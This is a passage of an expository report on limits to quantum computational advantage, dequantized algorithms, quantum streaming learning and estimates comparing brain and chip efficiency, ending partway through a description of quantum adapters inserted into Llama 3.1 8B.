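For a long time, the need for structure was a rule of thumb with only partial proofs. In 1998 Robert Beals and colleagues proved it for yes-or-no questions that have an answer for every possible string of bits. For these, the number of classical queries needed is at most about the sixth power of the number of quantum queries, and later work reduced this to the fourth power. Aaronson and Ambainis proved something similar for problems in which neither the order nor the labels of the entries matter, such as checking whether a list contains each number once or twice. They also conjectured a much more general rule, which *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (Turturean, 2026) proved in November 2026. David Turturean's research system, which ran an unreleased Anthropic model, found the argument, and the proof checker Lean verified it.

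Suppose a quantum algorithm answers a yes-or-no question about a string of bits after *T* queries. It follows that, for any tolerable error ε and failure fraction δ, a classical algorithm can estimate the quantum algorithm's probability of answering yes to within ε on all but a fraction δ of the possible strings, using at most (4*T*)⁸ε⁻¹⁴δ⁻⁸ queries.

Beals and colleagues had shown that the probability that a quantum algorithm answers yes is a polynomial in the input bits, with degree at most 2*T*. Turturean proved that if such a polynomial has degree *d* and its values have variance *v*, then some bit has an influence of at least (*v*/*d*)⁷, where influence measures how much the value changes, on average, when the bit flips. The classical algorithm reads the most influential bit, substitutes its value into the polynomial, and repeats until the polynomial is almost constant. Blanc, Docter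 and colleagues (2026) note in *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture* that the best earlier bound for general polynomials let the influence shrink exponentially as the degree grew. With influences that small, the classical algorithm could need exponentially many reads.

The theorem limits how fast the number of classical queries grows with the number of quantum queries, but the bound can still be very large. For ten quantum queries and an ε and δ of one tenth, the formula allows about 7 × 10³⁴ classical queries, so reading the whole string would nearly always take fewer. Doubling the number of quantum queries multiplies the bound by 256. An exponential gap would grow far faster, so the theorem rules one out for yes-or-no questions on most strings.

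The words "most strings" are essential. Aaronson and Ambainis discuss a problem in which every input either contains a certain hidden pattern or differs greatly from every string that does. Nearly all strings meet this condition, and a quantum computer can tell the two kinds apart with exponentially fewer reads than a classical one. But a classical program that always answers "no pattern", without reading anything, is right about nearly all of them, so the quantum computer's advantage is confined to the rare strings that contain the pattern.

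The theorem also covers only yes-or-no questions, and the corresponding statement for search problems is false. In 2022 Takashi Yamakawa and Mark Zhandry described a search in which the computer can query a random function that maps each string to 0 or 1. It has to find a list of strings that all give 0 and that form a valid word in a particular error-correcting code when joined end to end. Quantum computers can do this quickly, whereas classical computers need exponentially many queries. The task isn't especially useful, as Aaronson admits, but it shows that an exponential saving is possible even when the function itself is random.

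The theorem also does not limit running time. A quantum computer might need about as many reads as a classical one and still process the data much faster.

The theorem has little direct bearing on machine learning, because photographs, speech and text are nothing like random strings. It doesn't rule out that quantum computers could help a machine learn from such data. But anyone who expects a quantum computer to need exponentially fewer reads on a yes-or-no task has to say which pattern in the data it could exploit.

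### Recommendation systems and dequantization

Machine learning looked like a good place to find such patterns, because much of it is linear algebra on huge tables of numbers. In 2008 Aram Harrow, Avinatan Hassidim and Seth Lloyd found a quantum algorithm for systems of linear equations whose running time, under certain conditions, grows only with the logarithm of the number of equations. However, it needs its input in superposition and produces a quantum state instead of a list of answers, and these limitations can cancel the time saved.

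In March 2016, according to *A brief history of quantum vs classical computational advantage* (2024), Iordanis Kerenidis and Anupam Prakash presented a quantum algorithm that avoided both difficulties. It recommends products to customers using a table with a row for each customer and a column for each product, and it assumes that customers fall into a small number *k* of types. It picks a product at random, favouring those the customer would probably like. Its running time depends on *k* and on the logarithm of the table's size, which is only about 47 for 100 million customers and a million products. The running time of the best classical methods then known grew in proportion to the number of customers or products.

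Ewin Tang, then an undergraduate working with Aaronson, tried to prove that no classical algorithm could match the quantum algorithm for recommendation systems. *A quantum-inspired classical algorithm for recommendation systems* (Tang, 2018) instead presented a classical algorithm that comes close. Researchers call this kind of result a dequantization.

The explanation lies in how Kerenidis and Prakash stored the data. To load a row into a quantum state quickly, they kept it in a tree. The bottom of the tree holds the square of each entry, and each branching point holds the sum of the two values below it. For a row with the entries 3, 0, 4 and 0, the bottom holds 9, 0, 16 and 0, the two branching points above hold 9 and 16, and the top holds 25. A classical program can start at the top and go left with probability 9/25 or right with probability 16/25. It then reaches the 3 or the 4 with probability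 proportional to its square, just as measuring the quantum state would.

This kind of sampling finds the large entries, which matter most, without reading the rest. Tang's algorithm uses it to draw a modest number of rows, works out the main types of customer from them, and then draws a recommendation for the customer in question. Its running time also grows only with the logarithm of the table's size, so the quantum algorithm's exponential advantage had come from the way the data were stored.

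Tang's algorithm was not ready for use. Its running time grew roughly as *k*¹², and like the quantum algorithm, it assumed that the shop already knows a fixed fraction of all its customers' preferences, which no real shop does. But other researchers soon applied the same idea to more quantum algorithms for linear algebra and found more efficient versions.

Dequantized algorithms could not close the gap completely. *The Quartic Gap Between Quantum and Dequantized Algorithms for Linear Algebra* (Chakrabarti, Herman and colleagues, 2026) expresses the number of reads an algorithm needs in terms of ρ, whose square is roughly the number of independent patterns that contribute substantially to the table. For systems of linear equations, quantum algorithms need about ρ reads, and the best dequantized ones need about ρ⁴. With the help of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, which found the main result, Chakrabarti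 and colleagues proved that no classical algorithm with this kind of access can do much better than ρ⁴ in the worst case. If ρ is 100, a quantum algorithm needs roughly a hundred reads, while a classical one may need as many as a hundred million.

A fourth-power saving could be useful. Chakrabarti and colleagues cite an estimate that squared savings won't give a practical advantage on early error-corrected machines, but that fourth-power savings are considerably more promising. However, the proof uses specially built tables in which a constant fraction of the entries are unknown plus or minus signs, so a classical algorithm can do little better than read the whole table. Tables of customers' tastes are much more regular.

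Kerenidis (2026), in *Scalable Quantum Machine Learning*, objects that dequantization proves less than people often assume. The dequantized algorithms seem slower in practice than ordinary classical methods, which read the whole table, so quantum linear algebra might still beat the methods people use. Kerenidis has an interest in the question, as a co-author of the original algorithm and through a quantum company, but the objection is fair. Settling it will take large, fast quantum computers, which don't exist yet.

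### Trainable circuits and their classical substitutes

Another line of research imitates neural networks. A trainable quantum circuit is a sequence of quantum operations. Some operations encode the data, and others have adjustable angles. The circuit's output is the average of many measurements, and a classical program adjusts the angles to reduce the error, much as it would adjust a neural network's weights.

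Masot-Llima, Gil-Fuster and colleagues (2025), in *Prospects for quantum advantage in machine learning from the representability of functions*, studied when a classical computer can replace such a circuit. Each setting of the angles gives a function from inputs to outputs. Masot-Llima and colleagues say a classical computer can "evaluate" these functions if, for every setting, some fast classical program computes its function. It can "identify" them if there is also a fast way to get from the angles to the right outputs. A classical computer that can do both can simulate the circuit.

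A fast classical program might exist for every setting of a quantum circuit's angles, even though nobody can work out which program matches which angles. Simulation then fails, but a developer who only wants to learn from data may not need it. The developer can instead train a classical surrogate, which is a classical model that covers the same family of functions. Only circuits whose functions have no fast classical program cannot be replaced this way. Such circuits exist if quantum computers are faster than classical ones at some problems, as most theorists believe.

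The difficulty of simulating a quantum circuit on a classical computer depends partly on the circuit's depth, meaning its number of layers of operations. If a chain of qubits interacts only with its neighbours and the depth grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of qubits, the qubits become only weakly entangled, and classical methods can track them. The difficulty also depends on the number of T gates, which are operations outside a basic set that classical computers simulate easily. With a standard method, the computation needed to simulate *t* T gates grows like 4ᵗ, which is about a million for ten gates and 10³⁰ for fifty. A circuit that is hard to simulate must therefore be fairly demanding to build.

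Demanding circuits are often also hard to train. As Kerenidis explains, slightly adjusting any angle in a typical large circuit changes the error by an exponentially small amount, so the training program can't determine which way to adjust it. Researchers have found designs that avoid this problem, but many of these are easy to simulate classically. One well-known family, quantum convolutional networks, did well in tests mainly because the test data were easy.

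Kerenidis proposes a circuit that would be trainable and hard for a classical computer to imitate. At the suggested size, the best known classical method needs about 10¹⁵ operations for each use of the circuit. But a function can be hard to imitate without being useful, and Kerenidis accepts that only trials on real tasks can show whether these functions are useful. Chang and Cerezo (2025) draw a similar conclusion about the whole field in *A Primer on Quantum Machine Learning*. Quantum learners have proven advantages on contrived tasks, but dequantization has eliminated several advantages that had seemed promising for practical problems. The evidence for an advantage is better when the data come from quantum experiments.

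### Learning from a stream of data with little memory

*Exponential quantum advantage in processing massive classical data* (Zhao, Zlokapa and colleagues, April 2026) makes the best case so far for quantum hardware in machine learning, and the saving it proves is in memory. Earlier quantum algorithms for linear algebra usually assumed a special memory that a quantum computer can read in superposition. Such a memory needs so much classical control equipment that the equipment alone could often solve the problem. The paper's method, quantum oracle sketching, does not need this special memory. It uses each piece of data once as it arrives and then discards it.

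Suppose there are *N* items, each with a hidden value of 0 or 1, and the data are random samples that each give one item and its value. Many quantum algorithms need an operation that flips the sign of the amplitude of every item whose value is 1. Turning an amplitude's angle, called its phase, by half a circle flips its sign. Each time a sample shows an item with the value 1, the quantum computer turns that item's phase by *N*/*M* of a half-circle, where *M* is the total number of samples. It does nothing when the value is 0.

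With 1,000 items and a million samples, for example, each turn is a thousandth of a half-circle. Each item comes up about 1,000 times, so its turns add up to roughly the half-circle that a sign flip requires. The count for an item will typically be off by about 30, so its total turn will be off by about 3 percent. But turning one item's phase doesn't affect the others, so the errors don't build up across items, and turns that are too large tend to cancel turns that are too small. Zhao and colleagues prove that the overall error is of order *N*/*M*, or about a thousandth here. For random rotations in general, the error is of order *N*²/*M*, and the extra factor of *N* would have eliminated the advantage.

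One sign-flipping operation counts as one query. If an algorithm makes *Q* queries and its total error can be at most ε, each query can have an error of only ε/*Q*, which takes about *NQ*/ε samples. The whole algorithm therefore needs about *NQ*²/ε samples, and Zhao and colleagues prove that no method of turning samples into queries can do better in general. The algorithm needs little memory, since labelling a million items takes only 20 qubits, plus some working space.

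The classical part of the proof uses a machine's memory to limit how much it can learn. Zhao and colleagues scatter each useful piece of information across blocks of about *N* noisy samples, so a machine has to remember information from one block to the next to make sense of it. A machine with *S* bits of memory carries at most *S* bits across each boundary between blocks. There are about *M*/*N* boundaries in *M* samples, so the machine can gather at most about *SM*/*N* bits of useful information. If a classical algorithm needs *Q*_C queries to solve the problem, *SM*/*N* must be at least of order *Q*_C, so *MS* must be at least of order *N* × *Q*_C.

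If the classical machine gets as many samples as the quantum one, about *NQ*² at a fixed error, the *N* cancels and the classical machine needs a memory of at least order *Q*_C/*Q*². The quantum computer therefore saves memory only if its number of queries, *Q*, grows more slowly than the square root of the classical number, *Q*_C. Grover's search saves none, because *Q*_C and *Q*² are both about *N*.

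Zhao and colleagues get a very large saving from a problem called Forrelation. In its simplest version, the input encodes two functions, and the question is whether one of them closely matches the Fourier transform of the other. For an input of length *N*, a classical computer needs about √*N* queries, while a quantum computer needs a fixed number however long the input is. In versions that link more functions in a similar way, the quantum computer still needs a fixed number of queries, but the classical number comes close to *N*, so the classical machine's memory has to be nearly as large as the data.

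They then show that three standard tasks are at least as hard for a classical machine. The first is estimating a property of the solution to a large system of linear equations. The second is classifying items with a linear rule, which checks whether a weighted sum of each item's features is positive. The third is dimension reduction, which finds the direction in which the data vary most. For all three, the quantum computer's memory grows only as a power of the logarithm of the problem's size, whereas a classical machine given the same samples needs memory that grows almost in proportion to the size. If the data keep changing while the underlying rule stays the same, a classical machine with less memory than that needs more samples, by a factor that grows faster than any fixed power of the size.

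The quantum computer's final measurements produce a small classical model that an ordinary computer can use to label new examples. Unlike the advantage claimed for Shor's algorithm, these results don't depend on an unproven assumption that some problem is hard for classical computers. The memory gap remains even if the classical machine has unlimited time to process each sample.

Zhao and colleagues also tested the method on real data, classifying film reviews from the Internet Movie Database and using RNA sequencing data to look for the main direction of variation in gene activity among individual blood cells. For the same performance, the quantum method needed fewer than 60 logical qubits. Classical methods that store the data, and quantum methods that rely on the special memory, needed about a million times as much memory. The classical streaming methods tested needed about ten thousand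 times as much as the quantum method.

### Why the memory result is compatible with the Aaronson-Ambainis theorem

The exponential advantage on film reviews is consistent with the theorem that rules out exponential advantages without structure, because it comes from Forrelation, which has a very strict promise. Randomly chosen functions almost never match in the required way, so a classical program that always answers "no match" would be right about nearly every random input. The hard cases are chosen to include the rare ones that do match, and Aaronson and Ambainis themselves cite the two-function version as an example of a highly structured problem.

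The two results also concern different resources. In the query model, a classical algorithm can store everything it reads and choose what to read next. Zhao and colleagues limit the machine's memory and have the samples arrive at random and disappear. Under these conditions, even a polynomial saving in queries can produce a saving in memory, as long as the saving in queries is greater than a square root. Zhao and colleagues suggest that quantum computers might therefore regain a memory advantage for recommendation systems despite Tang's algorithm, but they haven't proved it.

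### How far the memory advantage goes

A classical machine with enough storage can keep all the data. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that such a machine's running time grows about as fast as the quantum computer's, and that it may be faster in practice because classical operations are quicker. The quantum computer also needs more samples as the problem grows, and the memory it saves can never exceed the space needed to store those samples. Suppose it took in a billion samples a second for a year, which is very optimistic. At eight bytes each, the samples would fill about 250 petabytes, or some 12,600 hard drives of 20 terabytes, which would be expensive but within a large company's budget.

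In the tests, classical computers needed to store only 60 million numbers (a million times 60), which take up less than half a gigabyte and fit easily on a phone. The comparison also counts one logical qubit as one stored number, although a logical qubit is far harder to build.

Zhao and colleagues ran these tests as classical simulations, not on a quantum computer. They couldn't simulate deep circuits on about 60 qubits, so they used their own theorems to predict how well the quantum method would do. They gave every method as many samples and as much time as it needed, so the tests don't measure speed.

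The proof that classical machines need so much memory relies on hard cases constructed for the purpose. A classical method that works on every dataset has to handle those cases, but a film company needs only a method that works on film reviews. Even a short list of words such as "awful" and "superb" can partly separate bad reviews from good ones. Zhao and colleagues leave comparisons with methods designed for particular datasets to future work.

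The tasks are also far simpler than what large AI models do. A linear classifier amounts to a single artificial neuron, while a language model has many layers of neurons that must be trained together. Nobody has proved a comparable memory advantage for training such a model. Developers also have little need to discard training text after one reading, since ten trillion tokens, at four bytes each, fit on two 20-terabyte hard drives.

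## Estimates of how brains and chips compare in energy, computation and data

The claim that living hardware is more efficient than chips rests on one example, the human brain. No theorem shows that living cells can compute anything with fewer resources than chips. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so it uses about half a kilowatt-hour a day and about 3,500 kilowatt-hours over the first twenty years of life.

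Comparisons of brains and machines often use total power. Chirimuuta, in *Neuromorphic Computing and Practical Medium Dependence* (2026), cites a comparison of a brain that uses 17 watts with a large computing cluster that uses 2 megawatts, about 120,000 times as much. But a cluster can work for thousands of people at once, so its total power is a poor measure of its efficiency. A fair comparison needs an estimate of how much computation the brain does per watt.

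### How much computation the brain does

Researchers ask how many floating-point operations (FLOP) per second would be enough for a computer, given the right program, to do every cognitive task a brain can do. They can't count the brain's own FLOP because brains don't do floating-point arithmetic. Joseph Carlsmith investigated the question for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, starting from arguments by Dario Amodei, then one of its technical advisers. He consulted more than 30 experts and tried four methods (Carlsmith 2020, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*).

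The method Carlsmith trusts most counts signals between neurons. When a neuron fires, it sends an electrical pulse called a spike to its synapses, the junctions where it influences other neurons. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and he thinks an average neuron fires between once every ten seconds and once a second. That makes 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes arriving at synapses each second. One operation per arrival would cover a simple model of its effect, and a hundred would allow for complications, so the total is 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. Modelling what determines whether each neuron fires adds a similar amount.

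This estimate leaves out much of the brain's chemistry. Carlsmith argues that a process inside a cell affects what the brain can do only if it changes the signals the cell sends to others. Many chemical signals do that, but they tend to be slower or less precisely aimed than spikes, so he guesses that including them wouldn't raise the total much.

Another method scales up from a part of the brain that computers can roughly imitate. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that 10⁹ calculations per second could do the retina's job of detecting edges and motion. The whole brain is between a thousand and a million times larger than the retina, depending on whether one compares weight, neurons, synapses or something else, so by this method it would need 10¹² to 10¹⁵ calculations per second. But the retina does more than detect edges and motion, and newer neural networks that predict its output imply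 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ for the brain.

Carlsmith also estimated the brain's computation by scaling up from the visual cortex. One image-recognition network needs about 10⁹ FLOP per image, or 10¹⁰ FLOP per second at the ten images a second that people can recognise. He assumed that fully matching human performance would take a hundred times more computation, and that the task occupies a hundredth of the visual cortex. Scaling up to the whole brain gives 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, but he calls the two assumptions "very made-up".

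A third method compares how fast brains and computers move information. One estimate treats each spike at a synapse as a step along a connection in a network. Supercomputers typically have 500 to 600 FLOP per second for each step per second, and applying that ratio to the brain gives an estimate of 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. The remaining method uses a physical limit on energy.

Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as the human brain, and that there is less than a 10 percent chance that more than 10²¹ is needed. These are his own judgements, and the experts he consulted disagreed with one another.

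Later work hasn't narrowed the range. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) uses Carlsmith's 10¹⁵, while Sharma (2026), in *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, prefers 10¹⁶ and allows a factor of ten either way. *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) gives a much higher range, from 8.6 × 10¹⁶ to 1.7 × 10¹⁸, because it assumes that each spike takes 1,000 to 10,000 operations and that every neuron fires at its physical maximum of 1,000 to 2,000 times a second. At one spike per second, the same formula would give 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵, near the middle of Carlsmith's range.

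The lower rate is much more realistic, because spikes use a lot of energy. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) roughly estimates that the fruit fly's 140,000 neurons have enough energy to average at most about four spikes a second each, though some can exceed 200. An estimate based on maximum rates therefore implies more spiking than the brain has energy for.

### A comparison with a 2026 chip

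NVIDIA's Rubin GPU entered volume production in 2026. The company's figures for a 100-megawatt data centre with 40,000 of these chips work out at 2,500 watts and a maximum of 4 × 10¹⁵ 16-bit FLOP per second for each chip. If the 100 megawatts include cooling and networking, real programs reach half the maximum speed, and one 16-bit operation counts as one operation in the brain estimates, each chip does 2 × 10¹⁵ useful FLOP per second, or 8 × 10¹¹ per joule. Sharma uses a similar figure, 10¹² per joule, for AI hardware in general.

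The table shows what it would take to match one brain. The last column assumes that electricity costs ten cents per kilowatt-hour.

| Brain's computation (FLOP per second) | Rubin chips | Power | Compared with a 20-watt brain | Electricity per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 0.005 | 12.5 watts | 0.6 times | 0.1 cents |
| 10¹⁵ | 0.5 | 1.25 kilowatts | 60 times | 13 cents |
| 10¹⁷ | 50 | 125 kilowatts | 6,000 times | $12.50 |
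| 10²¹ | 500,000 | 1.25 gigawatts | 60 million times | $125,000 |

The chip is slightly more efficient than the brain at the bottom of Carlsmith's main range and about 6,000 times less efficient at the top. The other assumptions matter less. For instance, Rubin trains models nearly nine times as fast with 4-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers, which would cut the factor of 60 to about 7.

Existing hardware could reach even the last row's estimate of 10²¹ operations per second. An H100 does about 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations per second, so about a tenth of the 20 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI counted would be enough, running at half speed. Using that many chips to replace one person would be extremely impractical.

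In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), Carlsmith warns that a computer needs enough memory and fast data transfer as well as fast arithmetic, and that memory and data transfer are often the bottleneck. The neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich, for example, lacked the 10,000 terabytes needed to store the synapses in his brain simulation, so his program regenerated the simulated brain's anatomy at every step.

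Sharma puts the brain's storage at about 1,000 terabytes. Each Rubin chip has about 300 gigabytes of fast memory, so holding that much would take some 3,300 chips drawing 8 megawatts, even if half a chip could do the arithmetic. However, many copies of a model can use the same stored parameters. If each copy needs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, those chips could run about 6,700 copies, which brings the power back to about 1.25 kilowatts per copy. The machine is therefore much less wasteful as a replacement for thousands of brains than for one.

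### The minimum energy for erasing a bit

Physics sets a lower limit on the energy needed to erase information, whatever the material. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit must release at least *kT* ln 2 of heat, where *T* is the temperature in kelvins and *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. Erasing turns two possible states, 0 or 1, into one, and thermodynamics requires the lost disorder to pass into the surroundings as heat. At 300 kelvins, roughly room temperature, the minimum is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit, so one joule could erase at most about 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits.

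Carlsmith's remaining method applies this limit to the brain. At body temperature, 20 watts is enough for about 7 × 10²¹ bit erasures a second. If each FLOP erased eight bits, an ideal computer with the brain's energy could do about 10²¹ FLOP per second. If it used today's multiplier circuits, which erase hundreds of bits per operation, it could do only about 10¹⁹. Several experts Carlsmith consulted were confident that a computer wouldn't need more than this to match the brain.

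The argument isn't conclusive, because the brain's operations may be nothing like FLOP. In theory, a computer can also avoid almost all erasure by keeping its intermediate results and then running its steps backwards to clear them. A brain that worked this way could do far more computation with its energy than Landauer's limit seems to allow, although there is no sign that the brain does.

Brains and chips are very far from the limit. A brain that does 10¹⁵ operations a second uses about 7 million times as much energy per operation as the minimum for erasing one bit. Under the assumptions above, Rubin uses about 440 million times the minimum. Part of the excess is needed for speed and reliability, since a circuit that ran close to the limit would be slow and heat would often flip its bits at random. The limit depends on temperature and not on material, so it gives no reason to think that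 living tissue could eventually become more efficient than every possible chip.

Progress towards the limit has been uneven. The figures in *AI Compute Architecture and Evolution Trends* (2025) show GPUs' operations per joule rising almost fiftyfold between 2012 and 2020, but the 2012 chip used 32-bit numbers and the 2020 chip used 16-bit ones. With 16-bit numbers, Rubin is only two to three times as efficient as the 2020 chip. Much of the recent gain has come from using shorter, less precise numbers, which can't get much shorter than 4 bits.

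### Words heard and tokens read

The brain's advantage looks larger in its use of data. Surya Ganguli, a Stanford researcher who works on AI and neuroscience, said that current AI needs orders of magnitude more exposure to language than people do, according to Digital Watch's *Keynote-Surya Ganguli* (2026).

A rough calculation supports this. Someone who hears or reads 30,000 words a day takes in about 220 million words by the age of twenty, or about 290 million tokens at 1.3 tokens per word. The companies with the strongest models don't publish their totals, but Alibaba trained Qwen3, a family of models it released in 2025, on about 36 trillion tokens, roughly 125,000 times as much. For someone who takes in twice as many words, the ratio is still about 60,000.

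Children also learn from what they see. About a million nerve fibres run from each eye to the brain. If each fibre carries ten bits a second, the two eyes deliver about 1,000 terabytes in twenty years of waking life, around seven times the size of Qwen3's training text. But much of this data is repetitive, and people who are blind from birth learn language and abstract reasoning without it, so sight can't be the main reason people can learn from so few words.

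The head start from evolution that Amodei described to Patel may explain more, but the size of the human genome limits what children can inherit. The genome has about three billion letters of two bits each, or about 750 megabytes, which is far too little to specify 10¹⁴ synapses one by one. Evolution therefore can't have supplied a brain already full of knowledge. It could have supplied an excellent learning method, and a method that fits into 750 megabytes might also run on a chip if researchers could discover it.

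The comparison also ignores differences in what the model and a person learn. Qwen3's training text covers 119 languages, along with programming, mathematics, law and medicine, and no individual learns all of that. According to the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture* page, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in a 2025 talk that large chatbots have thousands of times more knowledge than any one person. Nobody has measured this precisely. If it is about right, the model gains thousands of times the knowledge from 125,000 times the text, so it needs perhaps ten to a hundred times as much text per fact as a person does.

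The gap in computation between a brain and a language model is much smaller than the gap in words, because the model does far less computation per word. At 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, a brain does about 6 × 10²³ FLOP in twenty years. Training a language model takes roughly six FLOP per token for each parameter it uses. The largest Qwen3 model uses 22 billion parameters for each token, so its main training run took about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or about eight times the brain's total. If the brain instead does 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, it has done more computation by the age of twenty than the model did in that run.

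This supports the efficiency claim for data, at least with today's training methods. It doesn't show that the material is responsible, because the learners also differ in starting structure and learning rule. Experiments on neurons in a dish can test more directly whether living cells learn from fewer examples.

### The argument that digital computing is inherently wasteful

Mazviita Chirimuuta, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, thinks the brain's material explains at least its low energy use. Her argument depends on what she calls practical medium independence. A system has this property if people could feasibly reproduce it in a fundamentally different material, using a formal description that accounts for everything the system is known to do. This is stricter than substrate independence, because a system fails if reproducing it would take a data centre the size of Asia.

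She illustrates the inefficiency of digital computing with a forearm used for signalling. A digital code allows only two positions, up and down, so the arm conveys one bit. An analogue code uses the whole range of angles. If an observer can tell eight angles apart, the same arm conveys three bits, although a shaky arm will cause more errors. The analogue code conveys more because it exploits the arm's particular properties, but this also makes it harder to transfer to something that isn't an arm.

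Digital computing makes use of very few of a transistor's physical properties. One range of voltages counts as 0 and another as 1, and chip designers spend energy on keeping temperature and other disturbances from affecting the result. This makes chips precise and able to run any program. Brains didn't need to be reprogrammable, and they evolved under constant energy shortages. Chirimuuta concludes that they must have evolved to use whatever their cells' chemistry offered, with low-energy local reactions doing most of the signalling and energy-intensive spikes reserved for fast messages over long distances. If so, a model of the brain would have to include this chemistry to capture all of the brain's abilities, and would then need too many computing resources to run on chips. She infers that humanlike AGI isn't feasible on digital hardware and would require living tissue.

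The philosopher Paul Thagard made a related argument in 2022, which Chirimuuta cites as a forerunner of hers. He reasoned that real information processing depends on energy, and the energy a system needs depends on its material, so information processing depends on its material and substrate independence is false. By "depends" he means that a change in one causes important changes in the other. He thinks the usual arguments for substrate independence overlook this, including those based on the Church-Turing thesis, which doesn't cover time or energy. He concludes that nobody should assume human thought will transfer to computers, but not that artificial intelligence is impossible.

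Thagard is right that two machines can compute the same thing using very different amounts of energy and time. But substrate independence is a thesis about abilities, and these differences affect an ability only when energy or time is limited. Animals face such limits, since one that takes too long to recognise a predator gets eaten. A robot with a small battery faces them too, but a data centre connected to a power station does not. If the robot ran on 20 watts, hardware as efficient as Rubin could do about 1.6 × 10¹³ FLOP per second, less than 2 percent of Carlsmith's 10¹⁵.

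Chirimuuta's step from "less efficient" to "not feasible" is weak. Brains probably exploit their chemistry because energy was scarce during evolution, but that doesn't show how much computation a chip would need to replace what the chemistry does. Carlsmith guesses that slow, diffuse signals add little. Chirimuuta answers that detailed chemical simulations need so much computation that nobody can extend them even to a single circuit of neurons. Both could be right, because a simulation made to study chemistry includes many details that a machine built only to match behaviour could omit. Chirimuuta cites a 2018 study in which a highly simplified model of part of the visual cortex did surprisingly well compared with a detailed one, and she accepts that neuroscientists haven't settled how much detail they can leave out.

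Her conclusion is also limited to humanlike AGI, by which she means a machine that has the full set of human capacities, including consciousness, because it approximates the brain's own methods. She allows that digital networks may already have an "alien" kind of intelligence. Her argument does not rule out an alien intelligence outperforming people, so it supports a claim about the efficiency of copying the brain but not of surpassing it.

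### Exact copies and pooled learning

Hinton agrees that digital computers waste energy by keeping software separate from hardware, but he thinks the separation is worth it. In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, Hinton (2023) says a machine could use much less power by learning to use the quirks of its own analogue circuits, as brains do. But what it learned would work only in those circuits and would be lost when they failed. He calls such computation "mortal", and calls digital models "immortal" because their parameters will work on any suitable chip.

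Exact copies of a model can also share what they learn. A thousand copies can each process different text and calculate a change to every parameter. All the copies then apply the average of those changes, so each learns from all the text. With three copies, for example, changes of +0.02, −0.01 and +0.05 to one parameter would average to +0.02. This works because a given parameter does the same job in every copy. No two brains have matching synapses, so changes copied from one brain to another would be meaningless.

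People have to share knowledge through language, which is slow. The largest Qwen3 model has 235 billion parameters, which take up about 470 gigabytes at two bytes each. Speech conveys about 40 bits a second, so speaking that much information would take around 3,000 years, while a fast network link can send it in minutes. Hinton said in 2025 that digital copies share information millions of times more efficiently than people do.

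Pooling lets a model process large amounts of data in a practical time, but it doesn't reduce the amount the model needs. One person reading Qwen3's training text at 30,000 words a day would need about 2.5 million years, while thousands of chips can process it in months. The supply of text and power may still limit how far pooling can scale.

Copying a model also spreads the energy used to train it across all the copies. At the efficiency assumed for Rubin, the main training run of the largest Qwen3 model would take about 1.6 million kilowatt-hours, as much as some 470 brains use in their first twenty years. Experiments and failed runs would add to that. But every human brain must learn from scratch, while a company can train a model once and run as many copies as it has chips for. With a few thousand copies running, each one's share of the training energy is less than a human brain uses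 in its first twenty years.

Hinton concludes that large-scale digital computing is probably far better than biology at acquiring knowledge. He adds that backpropagation, which needs an accurate model of the system it adjusts, works much better at large scale than any learning method yet found for analogue hardware. That advantage could shrink if someone invents a better analogue method, or a way to read the settings out of one analogue chip and adapt them to another. Transferring settings would make analogue machines easier to copy, but adapting them to each chip would probably use up some of the energy that analogue hardware saves.

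### Running costs and the ceiling on ability

A machine that is less efficient than a brain can still be more capable if someone pays for the power. If matching a brain takes 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, the electricity costs about 13 cents an hour. At 10¹⁷ it costs $12.50 an hour, which is less than many professionals earn. The chips cost more than the electricity, but their cost compares with wages in a similar way. A company that wanted ten times the computation of a human brain could buy ten times as many chips, but a person can't increase their brain's power use from 20 watts to 200.

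Sharma calculates that matching the raw computation of millions of brains would take a small share of the world's energy. Humanity uses about 2 × 10¹³ watts, of which data centres accounted for about 0.24 percent in 2024. If all of humanity's power went to AI chips running at 10¹² FLOP per joule, they could do as much computation as about two billion brains at 10¹⁶ FLOP per second each. One percent of that power would be enough for 20 million. Programs would still be needed to turn this computation into intelligence.

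Efficiency would limit machine intelligence only if matching people required vastly more computation than Carlsmith estimates, for instance because a machine had to simulate the brain's chemistry molecule by molecule. Chirimuuta acknowledges that researchers still need to estimate how much computation such a simulation would take, even for a single circuit of neurons.

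## Experiments with learning on quantum processors

Today's quantum processors are too small and error-prone to test the largest advantages that theorists have proved. Researchers have instead added small quantum circuits to ordinary AI models, or simulated quantum models on classical computers, to see whether the quantum versions make better predictions.

### Quantum circuits inside Llama

In *Quantum-enhanced Large Language Models on Quantum Hardware via Cayley Unitary Adapters*, Aizpurua, Singh and colleagues (2026) inserted quantum circuits into Llama 3.1 8B, a widely used Meta language model with 8 billion parameters, and ran the circuits on a 156-qubit IBM processor. All five researchers work for Multiverse Computing, which sells quantum-inspired methods for compressing AI models, so they have a commercial interest in the result.

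Llama represents each token as a list of 4,096 numbers, which passes through 32 layers. In one layer, the team added an adapter, a small trainable unit in a model whose other parameters stay fixed. It works as follows:

1. The adapter splits the 4,096 numbers into 1,024 groups of four.
2. It divides each group by its length, so that the squares add up to 1, and loads the results as the amplitudes of two qubits. The group 2, 4, −4, 8 has a length of 10, for example, and becomes 0.2, 0.4, −0.4 and 0.8. A classical computer stores the length and the signs.
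3. A quantum operation rotates these four amplitudes into four new ones. Six trainable numbers set each rotation, so the whole adapter has 6,144 parameters.
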